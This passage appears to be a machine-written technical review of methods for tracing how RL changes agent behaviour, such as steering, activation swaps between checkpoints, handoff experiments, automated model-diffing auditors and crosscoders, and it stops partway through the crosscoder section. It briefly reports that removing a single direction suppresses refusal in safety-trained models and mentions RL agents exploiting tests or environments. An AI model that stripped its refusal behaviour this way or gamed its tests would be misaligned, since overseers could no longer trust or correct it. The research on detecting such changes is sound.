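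Accurate prediction doesn't show that the model uses the direction. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for five traits in a tool-using Qwen model and turned each probe into a steering direction. The probes for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Steering with the tool-use direction produced more tool calls, but steering with the risk-taking direction only made the agent do less. Persistence had the weakest probe (0.561), and steering with its direction had no significant effect. But Yap judged steering mainly by requests for help and other tool calls, not by retries after a failure, so the persistence result is weak evidence against a persistence direction.

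### Removing and adding the direction

Refusal is the best-known precedent for a two-sided intervention. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction suppressed refusal in safety-trained models, while adding it could make them refuse harmless requests. For persistence, the equivalent result would be that the RL checkpoint retries less when the researcher inhibits d, and the earlier checkpoint retries more when the researcher adds d.

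How hard should one push? *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) has a sensible rule for agents:

h′ = h + α · g · d

Here d has length 1, and g is the gap between the average dot products with d in the two conditions being compared. With α = 1, the push is as large as the natural difference between them. For persistence, g could be the difference between the checkpoints on matched text. The paper estimated its directions on 200 coding problems, tested them on 100 others, and steered only from the first tool result onward. One of its models received a tool result in only 77 of the 100 runs, so the other 23 were not steered. An average over all 100 would understate the effect on the 77 steered runs.

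A null result may only mean that the researcher intervened in the wrong place or at the wrong time. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied whether models follow evidence in the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorized. In a Llama model, inhibiting the relevant direction at layer 15 reduced this behaviour by about 20 percentage points compared with random directions, but inhibiting it at layer 21 did almost nothing. Yap found that steering toward autonomy worked while the model was processing the prompt, but had no effect if it began only once the model was generating text. In an agent, tool results are also new input, so it would be a mistake to steer only the tokens that the agent writes.

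### The share of the behavioural gap

An effect is easier to interpret as a fraction of the difference that training made:

share from removal = (RL − RL without d) / (RL − earlier)

share from addition = (earlier with d − earlier) / (RL − earlier)

In the example, removing d closes (60 − 45) / (60 − 20) = 15/40, or 37.5%, of the gap. Adding it closes (32 − 20) / 40, or 30%. So d accounts for a substantial part of the change in persistence, but more than half of the gap remains after d is removed.

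Gupta and Gupta use the addition formula. Their starting model followed the prompt in 46.7% of cases, the steered model in 58.4%, and a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers) in 75.9%. Steering recovered 40% of the gain. They also report the three rates, because the ratio depends on both endpoints. A drop from 24% to 22.5%, with an earlier rate of 20%, would also give a share of 37.5%, but with 200 cases it would be indistinguishable from noise.

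Even the 15-point drop is fairly uncertain. With 200 independent cases per condition, its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, or from 13% to 62% of the gap. Comparing both conditions on the same histories should narrow the interval.

Shares also don't have to add up to 100%. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied parts of an RL update to Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 18.9% without the update and 43.1% with all of it. Updating only the modules that write into the residual stream gave 25.0%, and updating only the others gave 34.3%. By the formula, the two parts close 25% and 64% of the gap, and the remaining 11% appears only when both are present. A single intervention can also close more than 100% of the gap. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models to reproduce the gains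 of their RL-trained versions in mathematics, and on one test set their smallest model closed 107% of the gap.

Steering can break the format of a tool call, so a researcher who calculates the retry rate only over valid actions is comparing different sets of cases. Gupta and Gupta found that this kind of shift in the denominator changed one of their estimates by a factor of four. It is safer to fix the 200 cases in advance, count retries over all of them, and report invalid actions separately.

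### Random directions, side effects and timing

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations disrupts the model, and a disrupted agent may well retry less, whatever the vector represents. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore counts a direction as causal only if its effect significantly exceeds those of 100 random directions of equal length and ten irrelevant directions derived from word pairs. The irrelevant directions are probably the harder control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses, which makes its effect easy to exceed.

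When Gupta and Gupta inhibited the real direction in their DPO model, 42.5% of answers followed the prompt, compared with 70.1% for random directions of equal size. Venhoff and colleagues replaced their learned directions with random ones in two models, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 77% to −28% and −13%, meaning that the models steered with random directions did worse than their base models.

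The intervention should leave other abilities intact. For persistence, the checks should cover success on tasks without failures, the validity of tool calls, and whether the agent still stops when a retry cannot work. Gupta and Gupta also measured how much steering shifted the next-token probabilities. The dose that recovered 40% of the gain exceeded their limit on this shift, and the largest dose that passed all their checks recovered 35%.

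The choice of test cases can produce an apparent effect. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL and with supervised fine-tuning from the same base and the same data, which is a good design for separating the effects of RL from those of its data. They then looked for features that were more active in the RL model on questions that it answered correctly and the base model didn't. Zeroing these features made the RL model fail on many of those questions, and amplifying them fixed up to 56% of the base model's errors on one benchmark. But on these questions, the RL model can only get worse and the base model can only improve. Because the benchmarks were multiple-choice, even random changes to the answers would have produced both effects to some degree. Results on two further benchmarks went in the same direction, which supports the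 finding if those questions were not selected in the same way. A study of persistence should likewise include all 200 histories, not only those where the RL checkpoint retried and its predecessor gave up.

If d drives persistence, activation along d and persistence should also rise together during training. In Gupta and Gupta's DPO run, the rate of following the prompt rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training, while the direction barely rotated (its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.96). In contrast, Shi and colleagues found that the 50 features most specific to the RL model hardly overlapped between neighbouring checkpoints until late in their RL runs. They trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, which could exaggerate the turnover, although the same procedure found plenty of overlap under supervised fine-tuning. Measuring one fixed d at every checkpoint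 avoids the problem of comparing separate dictionaries.

Timing is rather weak evidence either way, because many quantities rise steadily during training. A run in which persistence jumps, or rises and then falls, would be much more informative than five checkpoints on a smooth curve.

### Swapping activations between checkpoints

Unlike steering, where the researcher chooses the strength, a swap uses activations that a model actually produced. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates ordinary activation patching with a model that processes "The Colosseum is in" while the researcher replaces one activation with its counterpart from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried the relevant information. *Weight Patching* (2026) formally defines the cross-model version, in which the text stays the same and the replacement comes from the other checkpoint.

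A researcher can swap the whole residual stream at a layer or just the part along d. Let h_E and h_L be the activations of the earlier and later checkpoints on the same token. Then

h′ = h_E + ((h_L − h_E) · d) d

gives the earlier checkpoint the later one's exact amount of d and leaves everything else alone. Unlike steering with a constant, this also reproduces the moments at which RL made d more active.

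Swaps depend on several conditions, most of which Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, sets out and checks:

- The checkpoints share an architecture, and both read the same token IDs in the same positions.
- After a swap of the full state, the later layers recompute their attention keys and values for every position instead of using the other model's cache.
- Every condition uses the same output layer to turn the final state into scores.
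- Swapping a model's own activations back into itself reproduces its original output exactly.
- The same coordinates still mean the same thing in both checkpoints. Zhou fitted a rotation to align them, which hardly changed the result (1.609 before and 1.615 after).

A swap also needs a criterion for success. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that a complete residual state may carry several properties at once, and looks for the specific behaviour the donor state should produce rather than mere damage. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds a random replacement of equal length to separate the effect of disruption from that of the imported content. The metric is worth fixing in advance, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input can lead to quite different conclusions.

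In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared checkpoints from before and after a real RL stage. They studied how far a hint such as "I think the answer is B" pulls a model toward a wrong answer, which RL had made worse in two open models. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns (the weights that determine which earlier tokens each token draws on) in six middle layers. This swap moved 61% to 73% of the difference, in both directions. At first the control failed for one model, because swapping some random sets of layers moved just as much. Those sets included a layer that holds an important part of the same mechanism, which shows that a "random" control may hit the mechanism by accident. Once the team excluded that layer, all 20 new random sets per model moved less than 30%.

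Patching is also harder with agents because once the patched model takes a different action, the donor has to process the new text before it can supply the next activations. Most studies avoid this by measuring only the next token or a short answer. Another option is to swap weights, which produces a hybrid that can act on its own. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) did this with two versions of a code-writing model that differed in how often their programs timed out. Swapping eight middle layers out of 64 reproduced about half the difference, and swapping a block of 32 reproduced all of it or slightly more. But a layer contains far more than one direction, so swapping layers narrows down the location of the difference without identifying d.

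### Rival accounts

A direction can pass most of these tests and still not be something that RL created to make the agent persistent. The main alternatives predict somewhat different results:

| Account | d on matched text | Removing d after RL | Adding d before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| d existed already, and RL uses it more | Higher after RL | Fewer retries | More retries |
| Later layers read d differently | About the same | Fewer retries | Little effect |
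| The trait is spread over many directions | Slightly higher | Small drop | Small rise |
| d mixes two concepts | Higher after RL | Other behaviour changes too | Other behaviour changes too |
| RL taught a narrow habit | Higher on familiar errors | Fewer retries on familiar errors | Depends on the error |

**Training may make the model use an existing direction more.** If adding d to the earlier checkpoint produces the trait, that favours this account, because the earlier model must already have layers that respond to d. To test the account directly, researchers can estimate d from the earlier checkpoint alone, as Gupta and Gupta did before any training. The gains they traced to that direction came from DPO and supervised fine-tuning, because their GRPO runs hardly changed the behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model and recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models,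 but only 11% for models trained on another model's reasoning. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. However, they needed the RL model's activations to decide when to steer, so the base model did not supply the timing.

The change in use can be very small. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base and RL models on identical text and found that their predictions differed mainly at the first two tokens of an answer. Forcing the base model Olmo-3-7B to start its answers with a particular cue ending in "Okay" raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 42% to 78%. The RL version scored 75%. Similarly, a persistent agent might differ from its pre-RL version mostly in how often it starts a turn with something like "Let me try".

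**Training can change the layers that read a direction.** *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model that triggers backtracking in the reasoning model trained from that base model, but not in the base model. A search for directions that became more active could miss this kind of change.

Zhou's four-way swap can detect this kind of dependence. It combines the lower layers of either model with the upper layers of either model, and measures the score of the trained model's preferred token minus the score of the base model's preferred token. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, installing the trained upper layers raised this margin by 0.76 on top of base lower layers and by 2.44 on top of trained ones. The difference of 1.68 depends on changes in the lower layers. A model fine-tuned for mathematics showed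 almost no such dependence, with gains of 3.43 and 3.28 on mathematics prompts. If the RL checkpoint's upper layers increased retries even on top of the earlier checkpoint's lower layers, a change in how the upper layers use existing information would be a good explanation.

**Many directions.** A removal share of 37.5% is easily compatible with persistence depending on many directions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), transferring a fine-tuned model's activations in one chosen plane raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, whereas transferring 16 directions of difference reached 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. That second figure would be well above zero without any transfer, because it is a share of the fine-tuned model's performance, not of the gap between the two models. The next step for persistence is to remove d together with the next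 few candidates and compare the result with removing random sets of the same number of directions.

A single direction can combine two concepts. Yap's five trait directions mostly changed the same thing, whether the agent acted independently or deferred to the user. A "persistence" direction like that would increase retries, but it would also make the agent ask fewer questions and take more actions on tasks where nothing had failed. Researchers can measure all three behaviours. If they change together, "autonomy" is a more accurate label than "persistence".

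**The direction d may reflect a narrow habit from the training data.** If many RL tasks included a download that failed once and worked on the second try, the agent may have learned only to retry after that error message, and d may represent the message. Such associations can be arbitrary. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mixture, opening an answer with "Chicken" produced 37.2% accuracy on the mathematics benchmark, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data.

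*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides a quick check, which is to project the activation difference onto the vocabulary and list the highest-scoring tokens. Package names and fragments of error messages would suggest that the difference reflects the training data. A test with unfamiliar tools and new kinds of errors is stronger, especially if retrying cannot fix some of the errors. Changing the suspected tasks and repeating the RL run, as Wang and colleagues did with their data, would give the most direct evidence, but few groups can afford that for a large agent.

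## Experiments that start both checkpoints from the same state

Researchers can test whether RL changed how an agent responds to a failed command by letting both checkpoints continue from the same failure. A few groups have run experiments of this kind on agents, measuring behaviour but not activations. Their results still suggest where in a trajectory an internal difference is most likely to appear.

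### More attempts or more turns

An agent's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets and how long each attempt may last. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure that varies both. Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts solves the task when each attempt may last at most T turns. To estimate it, they run n attempts with that limit, count the c successes, and compute

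Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that K attempts drawn at random include no success. With 2 successes in 16 attempts and K = 8, it is 3,003/12,870, so Pass@(8,T) is about 0.77.

When K is large, the measure roughly shows whether a model can solve a task at all. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL to answer questions using a search tool, then gave each checkpoint 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 at least once and the RL model solved 81. The RL model gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance, since a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails all 64 attempts about 27% of the time. The comparison with supervised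 fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is firmer, because the RL model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed and missed only one that it solved. The researchers conclude from further analyses, including swaps between the policies, that RL mainly improved how the model used retrieved information and had less effect on what it searched for. If so, the tokens after a tool output are a good place to look for internal changes.

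Zhu and colleagues used the same measure to see what happens when turns are scarce. In one of their tasks, DeepCoder-MT, the model submits a program, sees the test results and revises, for up to ten turns. With eight attempts per problem, the success rates were:

| Share of the turn limit | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, RL | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 42.8% | 31.5% |
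| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 56.8% | 66.5% |

With a quarter of the turns, both RL models did worse than the models they started from. The problems are still solvable within the shorter limit, because a correct program could pass on the first turn. RL seems to have improved how the models use later turns and made their early turns somewhat worse.

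### Sixteen actions from every state

Zhu and colleagues then compared the models' individual decisions. They collected equal numbers of intermediate states from both models' trajectories, so that neither model's usual situations dominated, and sampled 16 next actions from each model at every state. They scored each DeepCoder-MT action by the share of unit tests the submitted program passed. For FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal, they could compute the exact value of each move, assuming optimal play for the remaining turns.

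They also built a second set of states, each just after an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the state if the move had increased the distance to the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the code, and they kept the result if it passed fewer tests. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the RL model acts better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
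| The same, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's eventual success after the error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| RL model's eventual success after the error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

So the RL model's typical action is no better than the base model's, and perhaps slightly worse, but its actions after an error are usually better. Zhu and colleagues describe the injected errors as proxies for real ones. Neither model made them, which keeps the comparison even, but an agent may respond differently to its own mistakes. To partly address this, they used 191 histories from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Each history ended in a real tool-call error, and about half came from each model. The RL model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

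These single-action results help separate skill from persistence. An agent that had only become more persistent would eventually recover from more errors, but its next action would be no better. Here the next action was better, so at least part of the improved recovery comes from better choices. The rates of eventual success could reflect both skill and persistence. Zhu and colleagues did not count retries or record when the agents gave up, so we can't tell from their data whether RL made the models more persistent.

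The RL model also improved relative to the base model over the trajectory, starting level or behind and moving ahead in the later turns. This may be largely the same effect, since later states usually come after more failures.

Over one DeepCoder-MT run, the agent's trajectory reward rose by 0.331, while the average score of its single actions on a fixed set of states fell by 0.097. All the states came from the base model's trajectories, so some of the fall could be due to the RL model being given histories it would not have produced.

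Other training settings avoid the decline. BudgetMix, a variant that Zhu and colleagues propose, draws a different turn limit for each group of attempts and tells the model the limit. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 38.1% of DeepCoder-MT problems at a quarter of the full turn limit, compared with 29.2% after standard RL, and 61.2% at the full limit, compared with 59.0%. The quality of its single actions held steady. Standard and BudgetMix checkpoints would make a useful pair for interpretability because they share a starting model, tasks and algorithm but depend on later turns to different degrees. A direction that grew only in the standard run would be a reasonable candidate for one related to dependence on later turns.

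### Small changes that add up

How different are the two models over a whole trajectory? Zhu and colleagues fixed the recorded histories and computed a cumulative log-likelihood ratio,

LLR = Σₜ [log π_RL(rₜ | hₜ) − log π_base(rₜ | hₜ)]

where rₜ is the model's full response at turn t, including its reasoning. On successful runs of Terminal-Bench, the ratio reached about 228 for trajectories from the RL model and 26 for trajectories from the base model. A value of 228 means that the RL model gives the recorded text a probability about 10⁹⁹ times higher than the base model does. Even so, the difference at each token can be tiny. If the trajectory has 10,000 tokens, 228 works out at 0.023 per token, which makes a typical token about 2% more probable.

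Single actions from the two models looked much more alike. The base model assigned an average negative log-probability of 12.20 to the RL model's actions and 10.25 to its own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

A longer text has more terms in the sum, so Zhu and colleagues also matched trajectories from the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The gap between the two models' trajectories was still 185.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 on BFCL. Any two different models can be expected to show some gap, because a model normally gives its own text a higher probability than another model does. The ratio also covers the reasoning, which the comparison of single actions leaves out. The results are therefore compatible with a small shift at every token or with a large shift at a few points in the reasoning, like the one Wang and colleagues found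 in the first two tokens of mathematical answers.

In either case, averaging activations over a whole trajectory could miss the change, because a mean dilutes rare events and lets opposite changes cancel. Suppose one decision in ten follows an error, and activation along a direction rises by 1.0 at those decisions and falls by 0.1 at all others. The overall average rises by only 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01. It would be better to analyse decisions after errors separately, and Zhu and colleagues' results are a good reason to choose that split in advance.

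### Checkpoint handoff

A comparison at fixed states doesn't show how often each agent gets to a promising state in the first place. Liu and Qian measured this with a method they call checkpoint handoff. One checkpoint, the reacher, acts first. At a chosen point, another checkpoint, the solver, takes over with the same environment and history. The success rate for reacher W and solver R is

J(W, R) = average of V_R(s) over the states s that W produces

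where V_R(s) is the probability that R completes the task from s. Each role can go to either of two checkpoints: one from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations (SFT) or its RL-trained successor. Zhu and colleagues, in contrast, started RL directly from the original Qwen models.

| Success rate, reacher → solver | SFT → SFT | SFT → RL | RL → SFT | RL → RL | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
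| TravelPlanner, 1.5B | 6.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 33.9% | 17.8 |
| TravelPlanner, 3B | 12.2% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 48.9% | 14.4 |
| TravelPlanner, 7B | 20.0% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 58.9% | 10.6 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms, 7B | 5.0% | 9.2% | 43.3% | 65.0% | 17.5 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms, 7B | 5.8% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 79.2% | 24.2 |

An ordinary evaluation sees only the SFT → SFT and RL → RL columns. The crossed columns make it possible to divide the total gain into a part from reaching and a part from solving:

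J(RL, RL) − J(SFT, SFT) = [J(RL, RL) − J(SFT, RL)] + [J(SFT, RL) − J(SFT, SFT)]

In the new rooms of ALFWorld, a text-based household, this gives 66.7 points for reaching and 6.7 for solving. But one could also switch the reacher first and the solver second, which gives about 42 points for reaching and 31 for solving. The two answers differ by the interaction term,

I = [J(RL, RL) − J(RL, SFT)] − [J(SFT, RL) − J(SFT, SFT)]

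The interaction here is 24.2 points, with a 95% interval from 13.3 to 35.0. It was positive in all five settings, so "the contribution of solving" can't be given as a single figure in any of them.

The ALFWorld design helps explain the interaction. Each reacher attempted 30 tasks four times, with up to 48 actions per attempt. After every action, the program tried all possible continuations to check whether the state was exactly two actions from success. When a reacher arrived at such a state, the program recreated it twice by replaying the recorded actions, and gave each solver exactly two actions to finish. An episode that never reached such a state counted as a failure.

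The SFT reacher arrived in 13.3% of its episodes in the new rooms and the RL reacher in 82.5%. The SFT solver completed the task from 56.5% of the 115 states that either reacher reached, and the RL solver from 95.7%. The RL solver succeeded from every state where the SFT solver did, and from 45 others. In one of those 45, the agent was holding a pencil that belonged on a shelf. The SFT solver planned in its reasoning to go straight to the nearest shelf, but it used its first action to look around and ran out of turns. The RL solver walked to a shelf and put the pencil there.

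The success rate in this design is the arrival rate times the completion rate, which for the RL model in both roles is 0.825 × 0.960 = 0.792. A better solver can help only in episodes that arrive, so an interaction would appear even if RL had improved reaching and solving through unrelated changes. Liu and Qian checked this by predicting the interaction from the arrival rates and a separate sample of completion rates. The overall prediction was 20.7 points, close to the observed 24.2, although the errors for individual task types ranged from −12 to +25. The interaction is therefore not evidence that a single internal change improved both abilities, and researchers may need to look for at least two.

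This interaction is the estimate that changes sign when evaluators keep only the reached states. It becomes −12.6 points, with an interval from −45.8 to 22.7. The SFT reacher arrived in 16 episodes from six tasks, while the RL reacher arrived in 99 episodes from 28 tasks. The filtered estimate therefore compares solvers on two different sets of tasks. It also leaves out the difference in arrival rates, which is most of what RL changed here.

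The SFT model often repeated actions that had no effect, so a simple count of attempts would make it look very persistent. Of the 104 episodes in which it never arrived, 102 ended in loops of actions that changed nothing. It repeated its previous action on 66.7% of steps, compared with 43.4% for the RL model. More turns hardly helped it. In the familiar rooms, the SFT model arrived in 15.8% of episodes with 48 actions, while the RL model arrived in 47.5% with only eight. A direction fitted to the difference between continuing and stopping could therefore be more active in the less capable agent. Researchers should label repeated attempts and changed attempts separately before they look for a direction.

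TravelPlanner, where the agent gathers information from a database and then writes a travel plan, has no such check of the distance to success. Liu and Qian cut each of the 180 trajectories just before the reacher's last response and allowed the solver up to four more responses. At 1.5B parameters, an RL history barely raised the SFT solver's success rate (7.8% against 6.1%), but at 7B it nearly doubled it. The intervals for the three sizes overlap, so the trend with model size may not be real.

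Liu and Qian found that the RL checkpoint has a large advantage when both checkpoints start from the same state, which seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL doesn't improve the typical action. The most likely explanation is that a state two actions from success comes late in the task, and Zhu and colleagues also found an advantage in late states. The two studies also used different starting checkpoints, and one that often gets stuck in loops is easier to beat. Nobody has run both protocols on the same pair of checkpoints.

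The handoffs also suggest that replaying a history written by another model barely affects the RL solver's success. It finished the task from 93.8% of the states that the SFT model had produced and 96.0% of those from its own checkpoint. However, there were only 16 SFT-produced states, and activations could differ even when success rates are similar.

### Same-model controls

Two continuations from one state can diverge even if the same model produces both. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this divergence by pausing coding agents partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, rebuilding the environment, and continuing with either the same model or another one. The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, not checkpoints from one RL run, but comparisons between checkpoints have the same problem.

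Switching from the smaller to the larger model early in a run changed the next action in 73.9% of cases. But the smaller model also chose a different next action in 35.2% of cases when it continued its own run, even at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most probable token. When the larger model started the run, switching to the smaller one changed the next action in 76.7% of cases, and continuing with the larger one changed it in 5.6%. The environment is unlikely to have caused these changes, because 99.99% of the replayed commands returned the same exit code as before. Gonuguntla attributes the difference in repeatability to how the two models were served, since the smaller one ran in a numerical format (FP8) that gave less repeatable results.

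Without these controls, one would attribute the entire 73.9% to switching models, even though about half of it would have happened without the switch. Zhu and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging 16 actions per state, and Liu and Qian did so by pairing the random seeds. A same-model control is essential when an experiment samples only one continuation per checkpoint.

### Changes of habit

A model's score can also change because it has formed a new habit, even if its underlying ability is intact. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from the development of Evon, a 30-billion-parameter model for English and Indian languages. In an unreleased experimental branch, the score on tests that require two tool calls in one message fell from 69.5% to 0.5% after RL, while scores rose from 86.8% to 94.5% on simple Python calls and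 from 34% to 58% on a multi-turn test.

The model had learned to make one call per turn. When Raj and colleagues let it continue, it made the missing call on the next turn in 95 of 96 cases. They attribute the habit to a training environment that returned a tool output after every call. A researcher who saw only the first message might look for the internal cause of a lost ability, when what had changed was the point at which the model stops and waits.

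After RL, the released version of Evon answered in English on 91.7% of questions about Indian-language passages, up from 8.7%. The developers had not rewarded the use of any particular language, but English responses earned 0.168 more reward on average. The model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, and 94% of that gain came from putting the final answer in the expected box more often. A direction that seems to track mathematical ability across these two checkpoints might mostly represent whether the final answer is boxed.

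The same RL recipe can also push a habit in opposite directions, depending on the checkpoint it starts from. In *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision model first learned from demonstrations with one tool call, two or three calls, or at least four. The tools could enlarge part of an image or run Python code. All three copies then went through identical RL, which rewarded only correct final answers:

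| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Tool use before RL | Tool use after RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of training. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the success rate of those attempts, and D the success rate of attempts without tools. The overall success rate is A = IC + (1 − I)D. If the probability of each attempt grows in proportion to its reward minus A, then

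dI/dt = I(C − A) = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows only while it succeeds more often than answering directly, which roughly fits the data. Before RL, access to tools lowered accuracy by 20 points in the copy with the longest demonstrations, but by only 0.3 points in the copy with the shortest.

The demonstrations also differed in the amount of reasoning before each call, which averaged 623 tokens in the one-call set and 161 in the set with the most calls. Hu and colleagues suspect that too little reasoning led to poorly chosen calls. When they kept only the many-call demonstrations with the most reasoning per call, accuracy after RL rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random selection with a similar mix of examples reached 68.4%, so the reasoning probably explains only part of the gain.

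A direction for "call a tool" would presumably grow in one of these runs and shrink in the other two. Researchers would need several starting checkpoints to attribute a change to RL in general, and few activation studies have them.

### Automated search for behavioural differences

These experiments mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on harmless tasks, and none tested for environment exploitation or evaluation awareness. Resampling from truncated transcripts of a production agent comes closer to real use. In every experiment, researchers chose beforehand what to measure, but automated auditors can look for differences that nobody specified.

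*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that proposes differences between two models and tests them in separate steps. It groups similar prompts, collects responses from both models, and shows about 20 pairs of responses from a group to a language model, which writes a hypothesis about how the two models' responses differ. A second language model then scores how well new responses fit the hypothesis, without being told which model produced them. The pipeline keeps a hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

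To check the method, they gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden persona, testing 36 personas in four runs each. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though they counted only prompts about other subjects. They also compared a Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the pipeline confirmed a difference in 108 of 135 groups of prompts. For a much narrower edit to a model's knowledge, it confirmed 41. Many of the confirmed differences are weak. In the knowledge-editing case, the average AUROC was 0.63, so it is hard to tell from a single response which model wrote it.

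*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways of generating such hypotheses. In one, a language model lists the differences between paired responses and a program clusters them. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes the responses, and a sparse autoencoder applied to the reader's activations finds features that are more common in one model's text. The second approach is still behavioural, because it doesn't use the activations of the models being compared.

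A fixed set of prompts may never reveal a rare difference. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, the auditor writes its own prompts. It has ten turns, can request up to five responses per prompt from each model, and starts by assuming that the models are identical. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. It also found that Gemini 3 Flash, unlike 2.5 Flash, kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne".

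The auditor rarely reported a difference when the two models were the same. It was good at finding planted behaviours, such as replying in French to short prompts, but was better at describing the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. Other researchers had trained one test model to assume that the user is a woman, and the auditor never found this assumption. It reported only that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, which was apparently true. Google DeepMind attributes this failure to the test model, since its training had changed much more than the intended behaviour. But RL checkpoints also differ in many ways at once, so an auditor could easily report their new formatting and miss a new way of exploiting tests.

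For agents, the more serious limitation is that every prompt in these searches starts a new conversation, so the auditor can't discover what a model does after its third failed command. One could instead give the auditor a collection of recorded histories and let both checkpoints continue from each. Pope and colleagues' pipeline would need little change, since it could use groups of similar failures in place of groups of similar prompts.

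## Sparse dictionaries that compare two checkpoints

The auditor that never found a model's assumption about its user's gender could only read the model's responses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that two other behavioural methods also failed on a model with this assumption. A later check showed that the model had never expressed the assumption in its responses to the test prompts, so comparing those responses could not have revealed it. Comparing activations might have, if researchers could pick out one meaningful change among the many small ones that training makes. Sparse dictionaries are the main tool for this.

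### Training a crosscoder

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, describe the standard procedure. Both checkpoints read the same text, and the researcher records the residual stream at one layer. Each token then has a pair of vectors, h_E from the earlier checkpoint and h_L from the later one. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths:

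zᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · h_E + vᵢ · h_L + bᵢ)

Two decoders rebuild the two vectors from this shared list. Leaving out constant offsets,

ĥ_E = Σᵢ zᵢ dᴱᵢ  and  ĥ_L = Σᵢ zᵢ dᴸᵢ

So a feature has one strength per token but two directions, one for each checkpoint. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimize

‖h_E − ĥ_E‖² + ‖h_L − ĥ_L‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᴱᵢ‖ + ‖dᴸᵢ‖)

The first two terms measure the dictionary's error in reconstructing each checkpoint's activations. The last term, an L1 penalty, increases with the size of each active feature's contributions, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

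If a feature helps to reconstruct only the later checkpoint, training should shrink dᴱᵢ toward zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Rᵢ = ‖dᴸᵢ‖ / (‖dᴱᵢ‖ + ‖dᴸᵢ‖)

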